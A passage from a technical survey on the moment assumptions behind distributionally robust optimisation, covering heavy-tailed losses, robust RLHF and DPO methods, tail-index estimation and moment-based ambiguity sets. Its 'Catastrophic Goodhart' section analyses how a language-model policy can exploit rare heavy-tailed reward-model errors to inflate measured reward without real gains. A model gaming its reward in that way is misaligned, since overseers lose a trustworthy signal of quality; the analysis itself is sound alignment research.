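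A penalty on the coefficients gives no special protection to a minority, and rare inputs are again hard to tell from corrupt ones. Suppose one per cent of people have genuine inputs ten standard deviations from everyone else's. They add about σ² to the variance in that direction, which the assumption can allow. A robust mean estimator may still treat them as outliers, and ignoring them moves the average input by 0.1σ, which equals σ·√ε at ε = 0.01.

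## What do the guarantees assume when the model is a neural network or a language model?

Neural networks usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the model gives the correct label probability p, so it has no upper limit. But many convergence results for robust training assume that losses lie in a fixed interval, or that the variance of the gradients stays below a fixed number. According to *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), work on DRO with non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, typically assumes a bounded loss or something stronger.

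### An unbounded loss can have bounded gradients

Cross-entropy grows slowly as p, the probability the model gives the correct label, falls, so only very confident mistakes can give it a heavy tail. If the share of examples with p below u shrinks in proportion to u, the loss has an exponential tail. For the loss to have the tail of the running example, p would have to be below 10⁻⁶ on 0.5% of examples and below 10⁻⁴³ on about 0.01%.

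Training also depends more on the gradients than on the losses. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's output scores has length at most √2, however large the loss. For a linear classifier with inputs of length at most 1, the same bound holds for the gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient of squared error is unbounded, but in linear regression its squared length is 4L‖x‖², where L is the loss and x is the input. If the inputs are bounded and the mean loss is finite, the gradient therefore has finite variance, even if the loss has infinite variance.

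Deep networks lack such a guarantee because the gradient for one layer's weights also depends on the weights of the other layers. The gradient therefore has no fixed bound unless those weights are bounded.

### Training on small batches

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analysed a simple way to train large models on CVaR and χ² objectives. Each step has four parts:

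1. Draw a batch of n examples at random.
2. Compute their losses under the current model.
3. Find the worst-case weights within the batch.
4. Move the model against the weighted average of the gradients.

For CVaR, the third part gives equal weight to the αn largest losses and none to the rest. For χ², weights rise linearly with the loss above a threshold.

The method is biased because the opponent can only reweight the examples in the batch, so the worst case within a batch is, on average, at most the worst case for the whole training distribution. In the running example at α = 0.025, the true CVaR is 12.65, while the expected CVaR of a batch is 5.7 for 10 examples, 11.2 for 40 and 12.5 for 400.

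Levy and colleagues assume that the loss is convex and lies between 0 and B, that its gradients have length at most G, and that the parameters stay in a region of diameter R. The limit B largely follows from G and R, since the loss can change by at most G·R across the region. Their bounds are as follows, up to constants and logarithms and leaving out G and R. The last column gives the number of gradients needed to get within g of the best objective value.

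| Objective | Bias of a batch of n | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1/g² |
| CVaR | B/√(αn) | 1/(α·g²) |
| χ² ball of radius r | B·√((1 + r)/n) | r/g³ |
| χ² penalty with coefficient λ | B²/(λn) | 1/(λ·g²) |

The bound for CVaR has a factor of 1/α because only αn examples in a batch contribute to the gradient. At α = 0.01, the bound is a hundred times that for ordinary training. The older approach, stochastic gradient descent on the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, has a bound with 1/α². It multiplies an example's gradient by 1/α whenever the loss exceeds the current threshold, which happens for most examples while the threshold is too low. Levy and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only sampled losses and gradients can improve on 1/(α·g²) in general.

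The bias bound for CVaR contains B, so it doesn't apply to unbounded losses. But even without B, the bias of CVaR shrinks like 1/n if the quantiles of the loss change smoothly near the VaR. In the running example, the bias is about 1/(8αn) times the CVaR, even though the variance is infinite.

The χ² ball is harder to handle than CVaR or the χ² penalty. The variance of the batch gradient shrinks like 1/n for those two, but Levy and colleagues show that with the χ² ball, for every batch size there is a problem where the variance is of order r. They therefore train on the penalised version and adjust the penalty coefficient along with the model. The best known lower bound is r/g², so a faster method may exist.

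Their fastest bounds come from a different estimator, which occasionally draws a much larger batch and uses it to correct the bias of the small ones. In their experiments it did worse than plain batches because its gradients varied too much. Plain batches of 50 to 5,000 needed between 1/36 and 1/9 of the computation of training on the full dataset. In most cases, the bias was small for batches of more than 10.

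### Later results

Recent theory still assumes bounded losses. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) bounds the gap between CVaR on training data and on new data for losses between 0 and 1. The argument relies on the stability of the sample CVaR, which changes by at most 1/(αn) when one of the n examples is replaced. This limit does not hold when losses are unbounded.

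Other work relaxes conditions on the gradients. A uniform bound on their variance fails even for linear regression with squared error, because the variance keeps growing as the coefficients move away from their best values. *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) drops this bound for convex-concave problems, which minimise over one set of variables and maximise over another, and matches the best known rate. DRO with a convex loss has this structure, although the paper does not deal with DRO specifically.

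The gradient of CVaR also jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold. *Non-asymptotic analysis of SGLD with discontinuous stochastic gradients* (2026) allows for these jumps in a method that adds random noise to each gradient step. The analysis covers non-convex objectives, but its application is choosing a portfolio, not training a network. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists Levy and colleagues' objective among its applications.

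Weakening the conditions on smoothness or variance growth does not by itself deal with a heavy tail. If the gradient has infinite variance at every parameter value, one example can still cause a method that averages gradients to take a very large step.

### Experiments on subpopulations

Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. Their first dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones. Compared with ordinary training, robust training lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27%, with a negligible effect on average loss and accuracy. Worst-subgroup accuracy improved only slightly.

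The second dataset was ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. On the ten worst classes, robust training lowered the loss by 5% to 10% and raised accuracy by about four points. Average loss rose by up to 10%, and average accuracy fell by about one point. Levy and colleagues conclude that DRO helps most when the data contain distinct subgroups and when well-calibrated probabilities matter as well as correct labels. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, plain CVaR training improved worst-group accuracy on only one of three datasets.

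A linear classifier with a penalty on its weights usually cannot fit every training example, so some losses stay high and robust training can give those examples more weight, but a large network can often fit them all. If every training loss is at most 0.001, the worst-case average loss over any reweighting of the training examples is also at most 0.001. The gradient of each loss with respect to the output scores is at most √2 times that loss, so the reweighted gradients are also close to zero.

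A network that fits its training data almost perfectly may still do badly on new examples from a minority, and the training losses will not show it. Robust training can then make a difference only if it influences which solution the network reaches before the losses vanish, or if something prevents a perfect fit, such as a stronger penalty on the weights or early stopping. A guarantee about worst-case training loss is of little use here, because ordinary training achieves almost the same worst-case loss.

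### Robust training on human preferences

Developers often tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. If the preferred answer scores m higher than the rejected one, the reward model's loss on that pair is log(1 + exp(−m)). The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. A penalty on the policy's KL divergence from a reference model keeps the two close.

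Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It scores an answer by a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. In both methods, the loss on a badly misjudged pair is close to the size of the margin m, so a heavy tail in the margins gives the loss a heavy tail with the same index.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses a total variation ball for the reward model, the policy and DPO. As in Levy and colleagues' method, each step finds the worst-case weights within a batch. The theory assumes that the reward is a linear function of feature vectors of length at most 1, with a coefficient vector of length at most F. Margins are then at most 2F, and losses at most log(1 + exp(2F)), slightly more than 2F. Without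 such a limit on the loss, the worst case would be infinite at every positive radius.

The limit makes the worst case finite, but a batch can still miss it. Mandal and colleagues state that the batch bias is of order √(log n/n), but that cannot hold for every training distribution. Suppose answers have a single feature, equal to 1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, except that one pair in a billion is reversed. Let F = 5 and r = 0.1. The worst case puts 10% of the weight on the reversed pair, and the best coefficient is 1.1, with a robust loss of 0.33. Batches without the reversed pair push the coefficient towards 5, where the robust loss is 1.0. Larger batches help only once they are large enough to contain the rare pair. Li identified the same weakness of total variation for bounded losses in general.

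Mandal and colleagues trained models with two billion and seven billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on others. Robust training improved average accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks, most clearly on reasoning.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) uses Wasserstein, KL and χ² balls instead. Its method builds on REBEL, which draws two answers from the current policy and fits the change in their log-probabilities to the difference in their rewards by least squares. Squaring the error halves the tail index, so if reward differences have a power-law tail, a χ² ball requires their fourth moment to be finite. With the DPO loss, it requires only a finite second moment of the margins. Under power-law tails, the worst case over a KL ball is infinite for both losses.

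Sahu and Wells avoid the issue by assuming linear rewards with coefficients of length at most F and policies with coefficients of length at most B. The fitting error is then at most K = 8B/η + 2F, where η is a step size, and the loss is at most K². Their error bounds for KL and χ² still differ because the two divergences have different conjugates. The KL bound contains the factor exp(K²/c), and the χ² bound contains K² + K⁴/c, where c is the smallest value allowed for the scale variable in the dual formula. With B = F = η = 1, K is 10. At c = 10, the factors are about 22,000 for KL and 1,100 for χ². Reducing c to 5 raises them to about 485 million and 2,100.

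Sahu and Wells used a public set of human preferences that they had not trained on to measure how often tuning widened the log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the share was 72.9% for DPO, 75.0% for REBEL, 77.3% with a KL ball and 78.0% with a χ² ball. The last two are within each other's margins of error, and the measure does not show whether people preferred the new model's answers.

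There is also a problem with the χ² algorithm. To find the worst-case weights, it minimises

t + √(2r · average of (L − t)₊²)

over t, where the correct formula has 1 + r in place of 2r. For any radius below ½, the printed expression falls without limit as t decreases. With two losses of 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, the worst-case mean is 0.66, but the expression is already −5.3 at t = −10. At small radii, the weights therefore depend on where the search over t stops.

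### Uncertain labels instead of uncertain prompts

Other methods keep the prompts and answers fixed and allow for errors in the comparisons. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, consider a ranking of several answers and let the opponent replace it with any other ranking with probability r. The loss becomes

(1 − r) · (loss for the observed ranking) + r · (loss for the worst ranking).

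This is the total variation formula for a nominal distribution that puts all its probability on one ranking. The worst ranking lists the answers in ascending order of their current scores, so the algorithm only has to sort them.

For two answers, this loss stops decreasing once the margin m reaches log((1 − r)/r), which is 2.2 for r = 0.1, while the ordinary DPO loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows. The method therefore discourages extreme log-ratios, whereas robustness to a shift in prompts gives extra weight to pairs with high losses. Wu and colleagues report that the method largely preserves performance with clean labels and helps most when the top of the ranking is often wrong.

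During online training, the policy determines which answers people or a reward model compare. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this feedback can amplify small errors in the comparisons, and that robust DPO on a fixed dataset does not address this problem. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the reward with the probability that one answer beats another. This payoff lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no moment assumption.

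| Method | What may change | Assumed bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, reward model | prompts and pairs, total variation | reward coefficients at most F |
| Mandal and colleagues, policy | prompts, total variation | policy coefficients at most B; mean squared ratio of best to current policy at most C |
| Mandal and colleagues, DPO | prompts and pairs, total variation | policy coefficients at most B; reference log-ratio at most J |
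| Sahu and Wells | prompts, answers and rewards; Wasserstein, KL or χ² | reward coefficients at most F; policy coefficients at most B |
| Wu and colleagues | rankings, total variation | finitely many answers; policy coefficients at most B |
| *Robust Nash Alignment* | preference probabilities | finitely many answers; payoffs between 0 and 1 |

In the rows with a bound B, the policies are log-linear, so their log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of length at most 1, up to a normalising term. The log-ratio of any two such policies is at most 4B, so at B = 3 one policy can give an answer up to 163,000 times the probability that another policy gives it. A real language model does not have fixed features, and its architecture does not determine a value for B.

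### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty cannot do this if the errors are heavy-tailed.

The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Choosing a policy to maximise U within a limited KL divergence from the reference model is the same problem the opponent solves in a KL ball, with reward in place of loss. When U is heavy-tailed, the earlier mixture argument applies. Mixing in a tiny share of a heavier-tailed distribution raises the mean without limit while adding almost no KL divergence.

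Kwa and colleagues use a similar construction. They choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t for some constant c, and scale down the probability of all other rewards. Rewards above t then contribute at least c to the mean, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/P(U > t)) eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, for any reward level and any positive divergence level, some policy has a mean reward above the first and a KL divergence below the second.

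The construction also works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Some rule for choosing each next token given the previous ones can produce any distribution over texts, so a policy with the required distribution exists.

By contrast, if the true value V has a light tail, a small KL divergence permits only a small change in its mean. Suppose the error X has the distribution of the running example, V is standard normal, and we apply the construction to X.

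| Threshold t | New probability of X above t | KL divergence | Mean of X | Highest mean of V at this divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | unchanged | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 22 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 22 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000027 | 2,002 | 0.007 |

In the last row, the measured reward has risen by 2,000 and the true value by at most 0.007. If V and X are independent, selecting answers by X does not change the true value.

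The outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of V. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the second factor has no effect on V. If all exponential moments are finite, the mean of V therefore rises towards its upper limit as β falls, or without bound if V has no upper limit. If V and X are both standard normal, the mean of each rises by 1/β, so half of the measured improvement is real.

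The problem also arises without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that picks at random among answers whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the error X has a regular heavy tail and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the mean of V returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because almost every answer above the threshold is there due to error.

The guarantee also assumes that the error X is independent of the true value V. Suppose V is standard normal, and X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every value of V and have light tails. But as the threshold on measured reward rises, the mean of V among answers above it tends to 1 instead of growing without limit, because the highest measured rewards come from answers with V just below 1 and a large error. (The paper gives the limit as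 0, but its conclusion that true value stops improving still holds.) Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why optimising real reward models can lower true quality even when rewards look light-tailed.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice measured reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, and true value might then grow too. They consider failure more likely when training holds KL divergence at a fixed level, as developers often do. The policy can then gain more measured reward by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

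### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and seven billion parameters, to score 30,000 random token sequences. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Rewards looked approximately normal for the smaller model on random sequences and for the larger model on the chat model's texts. The evidence was ambiguous for the larger model on random sequences.

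They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards under the larger model. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the chat model's texts, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain only 0.026 in mean reward. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could raise the mean reward by about five standard deviations.

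These results suggest that neither reward model had the kind of tail the theorem requires, but they cannot rule out such a tail. The second policy in the table relies on errors that occur once in a trillion answers under the reference model, and 16,000 texts are too few to detect errors that rare. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Both reward models are also small by the standards of 2026.

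Bounding the reward prevents this failure but can create another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Profits are heavy-tailed, and clipped rewards give the agent no incentive to limit a loss once it passes the clipping threshold.

### A χ² penalty on the policy

Sahu and Wells describe a method called χPO that adds a χ² penalty to preference training in order to avoid over-optimising an estimated reward. The finiteness rule for χ² balls shows when this can help with heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the policy maximises the mean of U minus λ times its χ² divergence from the reference model. As long as no weight would be negative, the best density ratio is

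w = 1 + (U − E[U])/(2λ),

and the mean reward rises by Var(U)/(2λ). If V and X are independent, Var(V)/(2λ) of that is a gain in true value. The real share of the improvement is then Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), whatever the shape of the tails.

An error with tail index 3 and minimum 1 has variance 0.75. With this error and a standard normal V, about 57% of the improvement under a strong χ² penalty is real, whereas a KL penalty of any strength would allow an unlimited measured reward. With the error of the running example, the χ² penalty would also allow an unlimited measured reward, but a polynomial penalty of degree 3 would keep it finite.

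Even with a finite variance, the penalty must be strong enough. As λ falls, the policy gives weight only to answers above a rising threshold, in proportion to how far they exceed it. By Kwa and colleagues' result on thresholds, the mean of V then returns to its starting value. So as the penalty weakens, true value first rises and then falls, while the measured reward keeps rising.

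## Can the moment assumption be checked, and what can replace it?

Without further assumptions, no finite sample can show that a loss has a finite mean, let alone a finite variance. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts, but even a much larger sample could not have ruled out a heavy tail in the reward errors.

### A tiny mixture defeats every test

In 1956 Bahadur and Savage proved that, over a broad enough class of distributions, no test about the mean beats guessing and no useful confidence interval for the mean exists. A simple mixture shows why. Suppose P has a finite mean, and each draw from Q comes from P with probability 1 − η and from a distribution with an infinite mean with probability η. The mean of Q is infinite, but the probability that n draws from Q all come from P is (1 − η)ⁿ, which is 99% for n = 10,000 and η = 10⁻⁶.

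Suppose a test returns "finite" at most 5% of the time when the mean is infinite. Its probability of returning "finite" under Q is at least (1 − η)ⁿ times its probability under P. This product cannot exceed 5%, however small η is, so the probability under P cannot exceed 5% either. The test is therefore no better than one that ignores the data and returns "finite" at random 5% of the time. The same argument applies to the variance and every other moment. Tests for an infinite mean have the same problem, because truncating an infinite-mean distribution at a very high level makes its mean finite and almost never changes the sample.

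Upper confidence bounds on the mean fail too. Moving a probability of 10⁻⁶ to a loss of x raises the mean by about x/10⁶ but leaves 99% of samples of size 10,000 unchanged. A 95% bound that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean must therefore exceed x/10⁶ in at least 94% of samples from the original distribution. Since x can be arbitrarily large, the bound must be infinite in those samples.

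However, data can show that a moment is large, because clipping a non-negative loss can only lower its moments, and sample averages of clipped losses are reliable. With 10,000 draws of the running loss clipped at 100, the average of L^1.5 is about 3.7, with a standard error of 0.17. That rules out a moment bound of M = 3, but no sample can confirm M = 4, even though 4 is the true value.

Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, suggest using a bootstrap test by Fedotenkov to decide which moments are finite. The null hypothesis is that the moment is finite, and the test compares the sample moment with those of smaller subsamples. If the moment is infinite, the full sample tends to give a much larger value. The test's power depends on regularity assumptions about the tail, and a failure to reject does not show that the moment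 is finite.

### Estimating the tail index

Analysts usually assume that the tail beyond the data continues the pattern seen in the data. A loss L has a regularly varying tail with index a if, for every positive x, P(L > t·x)/P(L > t) tends to x⁻ᵃ as t grows. Such a tail behaves almost like a power law for large losses.

If the loss L follows an exact power law above a level u, then log(L/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, given that L exceeds u. The Hill estimator therefore estimates a by averaging log(L/u) over the k largest losses, with u set to the next largest loss, and inverting the average.

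Suppose the seven largest of 50 losses are 9, 7, 6, 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.8. With k = 3 the cut-off is 4, and the logarithms of 9/4, 7/4 and 6/4 are 0.81, 0.56 and 0.41. Their average is 0.59, so the estimated index is 1.69.

| k | Cut-off u | Average log ratio | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.28 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.58 | 1.72 |

Going from k = 2 to k = 3 changes the conclusion from a finite third moment to an infinite variance. For large k the standard error is about a/√k, so a precise estimate needs many extreme losses. If the true index is 2.1, a test at the 5% level needs about 1,080 losses above the cut-off to have an even chance of rejecting an index of 2. If the cut-off is set at the top 5% of losses, that requires about 22,000 observations.

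A lower cut-off gives more observations but can introduce a bias that more data do not remove. Adding a fixed cost of 5 to every loss in the running example leaves the tail index at 2, but the Hill estimate then tends to 3.4 with the cut-off at the top 5%, 2.6 at the top 1% and 2.2 at the top 0.1%. With 10,000 observations and the 5% cut-off, the usual standard error is 0.15, so the analyst would confidently and wrongly conclude that the variance is finite.

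The estimator also gives a tail index when the loss has no power-law tail. For a lognormal loss with log standard deviation 1, which has finite moments of every order, the estimate tends to 2.4 as the sample grows if it uses the largest 5% of losses, and to 3.0 if it uses the largest 1%.

The argument of Bahadur and Savage applies even if we assume regular variation. If a millionth of the running loss is replaced by a power law with index 0.9, the result is still regularly varying, but it has that index and an infinite mean. The Hill estimator converges to the right index for each such distribution, provided k grows with n but more slowly, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

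### How a small ball inflates extreme CVaR

In *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, Anand Deo accepts the regular-tail assumption and uses it to design an ambiguity set for very small tail fractions α. He first calculates how standard sets behave for such α.

For a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius r around the loss distribution,

worst-case CVaR = CVaR + r/α^(1/p).

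The opponent reaches this value by raising every loss in the worst α share by r/α^(1/p). The average p-th power of the distance moved is then α·rᵖ/α = rᵖ, the most the radius allows. The next table applies the formula with p = 1 and r = 0.1 to the running loss and to a standard normal loss.

| α | Running loss: CVaR | Worst case | Normal loss: CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 30 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
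| 0.0001 | 200 | 1,200 | 4.0 | 1,004 |
| 0.000001 | 2,000 | 102,000 | 4.9 | 100,005 |

The added amount is the same for both losses, so the relative inflation is larger for the one with the lighter tail. For a fixed α, the worst-case distribution has the same tail index as the nominal one, because adding a constant to large losses does not change how fast the tail falls. The inflation arises because the constant grows as α shrinks. The penalty dominates when the order p is below the tail index. With p = 2, the ball would add 0.1/√α, which is only 5% of the running loss's CVaR at every α.

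By contrast, polynomial divergence balls inflate CVaR less when the tail is light. Deo finds that, for light tails, they multiply CVaR only by a constant in the limit. For χ², the constant is 2 for an exponential loss and √2 for a normal one.

### A nominal model extrapolated from the data

Deo's method keeps the data where they are plentiful and models the tail where they are not. For a power-law tail it has four steps:

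1. Choose an intermediate tail fraction α₀, well above α, and take the sample VaR at α₀. Call it v.
2. Estimate the tail index from the losses above v with the Hill estimator. Call the estimate â.
3. Keep the sample below v. Above v, use the fitted tail P(L > x) = α₀·(x/v)^(−â).
4. Compute the worst-case CVaR over a φ-divergence ball around this model, with φ(s) = e^(s−1) − s.

For light tails, the fitted tail in step 3 falls like exp(−xˢ), where s is estimated. To choose between this form and a power law, Deo tests whether the tail index is at least some high value, such as 8, and uses the power law if the test rejects that hypothesis.

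The exponential φ excludes any Q with a heavier tail (a smaller tail index) than the nominal model. The density ratio of such a Q grows like a power of x, and the exponential of that power has an infinite average under a power law, so the divergence of Q from the nominal model is infinite. Within a ball of radius 0.01 around the running loss, a loss above 1,000 can be up to about 10 times as likely, and a loss above a million up to about 24 times. A degree-3 ball of the same radius allows factors of 39 and 3,900.

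Deo proves that the worst-case CVaR grows at the same rate as the true CVaR as α falls, for all radii and intermediate fractions in a fixed range. The result covers α of 1/n and below, where the plain estimate has almost no observations to average. For light-tailed losses, the ratio of the two CVaRs tends to one. For power-law losses, Deo proves only that the ratio of their logarithms tends to one, which would hold even if the worst case were always twice the true value.

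### What happens if the fitted tail is wrong

Extrapolation magnifies errors in the tail index. Take 500 draws of the running loss with α₀ = 0.05, so that 25 losses determine â, and let the target be α = 0.0005. Even if v is exactly right, the fitted CVaR depends heavily on â:

| Estimated index | Fitted VaR | Fitted CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 80 | 212 |
| 2.0 (true) | 45 | 89 |
| 2.4 | 30 | 52 |

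Each of the two wrong estimates is one standard error from the truth. The ball adds some margin, but if â is too high, the true distribution lies outside the ball at every radius. As α falls, the margin grows only like a power of log(1/α) while the underestimate grows like a power of 1/α, so the worst-case CVaR eventually falls below the true CVaR.

The choice of tail type also matters. Deo notes that his light-tail assumption excludes the lognormal distribution. With 25 losses above the cut-off, his test rejects an index of 8 whenever the Hill estimate is below 5.4, so it would usually classify the lognormal loss described above as a power law, which is a cautious error. Using a normal nominal model errs towards too little caution. In one of Deo's illustrations, with a true tail index of 3 and α = 0.01, the worst case was 0.3 times the true CVaR around a normal fit, 1.9 times with a χ² ball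 around the extrapolated model, and 1.1 times with the full method.

In simulations with 500 observations and a tail index of 3.4, the method's worst case exceeded the true CVaR in more than 95% of runs. Replacing a tenth of the losses with lognormal losses lowered this to between 87% and 93%, compared with 60% to 70% for an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the sample. This is a mild check on the tail assumption, because a lognormal tail is lighter than a power law and leaves the index at 3.4. Deo also varied α₀ so that roughly 6, 22 or 77 losses determined the index, and the results changed little. The example with a fixed cost of 5 shows that this stability depends on the distribution.

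Deo tested the method on the Danish fire losses that Birghila and colleagues also studied, using 30 overlapping windows of 200 claims and the CVaR of the full dataset as the benchmark. At α = 0.03, the method avoided underestimating the benchmark in 26 windows, and in all 26 it was less conservative than the χ² ball. He repeated the test on 5,982 days of returns for 48 industry portfolios from the Fama-French equity database. The method avoided underestimation in 27 of 30 windows and was 30% to 50% less conservative than the χ² ball.

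These results support the method at moderate tail fractions. But at α = 0.03, the worst share of a 200-claim window still contains six losses, so the fire-loss result provides little evidence about extrapolation beyond the sample. The method is most needed for such extrapolation, but no benchmark exists for it. Training would be harder still, because each candidate model has its own loss distribution and would need its own tail estimate.

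### What a cap leaves out

Capping the loss at B avoids tail estimation, but a guarantee for the capped loss says nothing about the excess. If E_Q[L^(1+λ)] is at most M, then the losses above B contribute at most

E_Q[L; L > B] ≤ M/B^λ,

because L is at most L·(L/B)^λ whenever L exceeds B. In a total variation ball of radius r, the mean of the actual loss therefore rises by at most r·B + M/B^λ. Raising the cap increases the first term and reduces the second.

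With M = 8, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the total is 1.8 at B = 100 and 10.3 at B = 1,000. The minimum is 1.63, near B = 54. A sharper bound counts only the part of each loss above B, which multiplies the second term by 0.385. The best cap is then 29, and the total is 0.86, the same as the Hölder bound for the same M. So unless the system enforces the cap, a guarantee for the actual loss still requires the same moment assumption.

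### Fixing the moments themselves

An ambiguity set can also consist of every distribution with given moments, which requires no nominal distribution or radius. Das and colleagues fix the mean of demand and its moment of order p, for any real p above 1. Scarf's 1958 newsvendor model is the case p = 2. They allow a general p because demand often seems to have a finite mean but an infinite variance. They cite one study that found that a power law with index 1.2 approximates sales on Amazon's bookshop, and another that usually found an index below 2 for books in Italy.

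If the unit cost is a share α of the selling price and the distribution of demand is known, the best order is the VaR of demand at α. With only a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and α small enough that ordering anything is worthwhile, Scarf's order is

m + (σ/2)·(1 − 2α)/√(α(1 − α)).

For m = σ = 50, the values of an exponential demand, the two orders compare as follows.

| α | Best order for exponential demand | Scarf's order |
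|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 117 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 296 |
| 0.001 | 345 | 839 |

Das and colleagues argue that the robust orders are sensible for heavy-tailed demand, even though the worst-case distribution for any given order has only two possible demands, which critics call unrealistic. For a large order q, the worst-case expected shortfall is about σ²/(4q). A single demand distribution with the same shortfall at every q must have P(demand > q) close to σ²/(4q²). This is a power law with index 2 and infinite variance, so it is not in the set. It matches the worst-case shortfalls, which come from a different two-point distribution for each order. For general p, the tail index is roughly p. In their experiments, the robust order beat the order designed for exponential or lognormal demand once they added a small share of heavy-tailed demand.

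The worst-case CVaR at α = 0.025 over all distributions with E[L^1.5] at most 4 is 29.5, while the true value in the running example is 12.6. More data cannot shrink this gap, because the set is defined only by the moment bound.

### Wasserstein balls limit the growth of the loss

With a Wasserstein ball, part of the assumption shifts from the distribution to the loss function, which the analyst can inspect. Suppose that moving an example by a distance D raises its loss by at most c + g·Dᵖ, for some constants c and g. Averaging over all the moves in a ball of order p and radius r gives

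worst-case mean ≤ nominal mean + c + g·rᵖ.

The worst case is then finite whenever the nominal mean is finite. Kuhn and colleagues use a growth condition of this type to expand the worst case for small radii. If the loss grows faster than the p-th power of the distance, the dual formula may also fail. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) credits this point to Gao and Kleywegt.

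*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) shows that if p = 1 and the loss changes by at most ζ per unit of distance, the worst-case mean is at most the sample average plus r·ζ. If the loss is also convex and the data can take any value, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that the worst-case mean is exactly the sample average plus r times the steepness of the loss.

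Under this exact formula, the ball can provide no protection. In the newsvendor problem, when demand has no upper limit, the steepness is the cost per missing unit, which is the same for every order. The ball therefore adds the same amount to every order's cost, so the robust order is the one that minimises the average cost over the sample.

A finite worst case also does not show that the ball contains the true distribution. According to Fang and colleagues, the classical result for choosing the radius from a sample of n points requires E[exp(‖Z‖ˢ)] to be finite for some s above 1, where ‖Z‖ is the size of a data point. Even an exponential distribution violates this condition. For d-dimensional data with d > 2, the standard radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d).

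The distance limits which shifts the ball covers. If recording an input in the wrong units moves one example in a thousand by 1,000, the order-1 distance is 1. A ball of radius 0.1 in this distance excludes the shift, but a total variation ball of radius 0.001 includes it.

### Sets defined by the loss

The set that Fang and colleagues build from the losses themselves uses what they call a targeted integral probability metric. It contains every Q that satisfies

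E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)] ≤ (estimated mean loss of θ) + r for every θ, and E_Q[‖Z‖²] ≤ Ω.

The set is constructed so that the worst-case mean loss of any decision is at most r above its estimate, which makes it finite without the moment assumption. The proof that the set contains the true distribution does need the assumption, because it requires the true second moment to be at most Ω. If the data have the distribution of the running example, no finite Ω satisfies this requirement.

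The radius depends on how accurately mean losses can be estimated from the data. For sub-Weibull losses, it shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the data's dimension. Fang and colleagues leave power-law tails to future work, but their method had the lowest average cost on new data in an inventory test with power-law demand, ahead of ordinary training and an order-2 Wasserstein ball.

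Fang and colleagues' result for corrupted data is weaker than it appears. Their method replaces the sample mean with a median of block averages, and the result assumes a loss variance of at most σ². They describe the error as shrinking like 1/√n when a constant share of the data is corrupted, but the indistinguishability argument for contaminated data shows that this is impossible. As printed, their proposition allows only failure probabilities so small that the error bound is at least 3.3σ at every sample size. The method still did better than outlier-robust Wasserstein training in a 50-dimensional regression test with 20% corruption.

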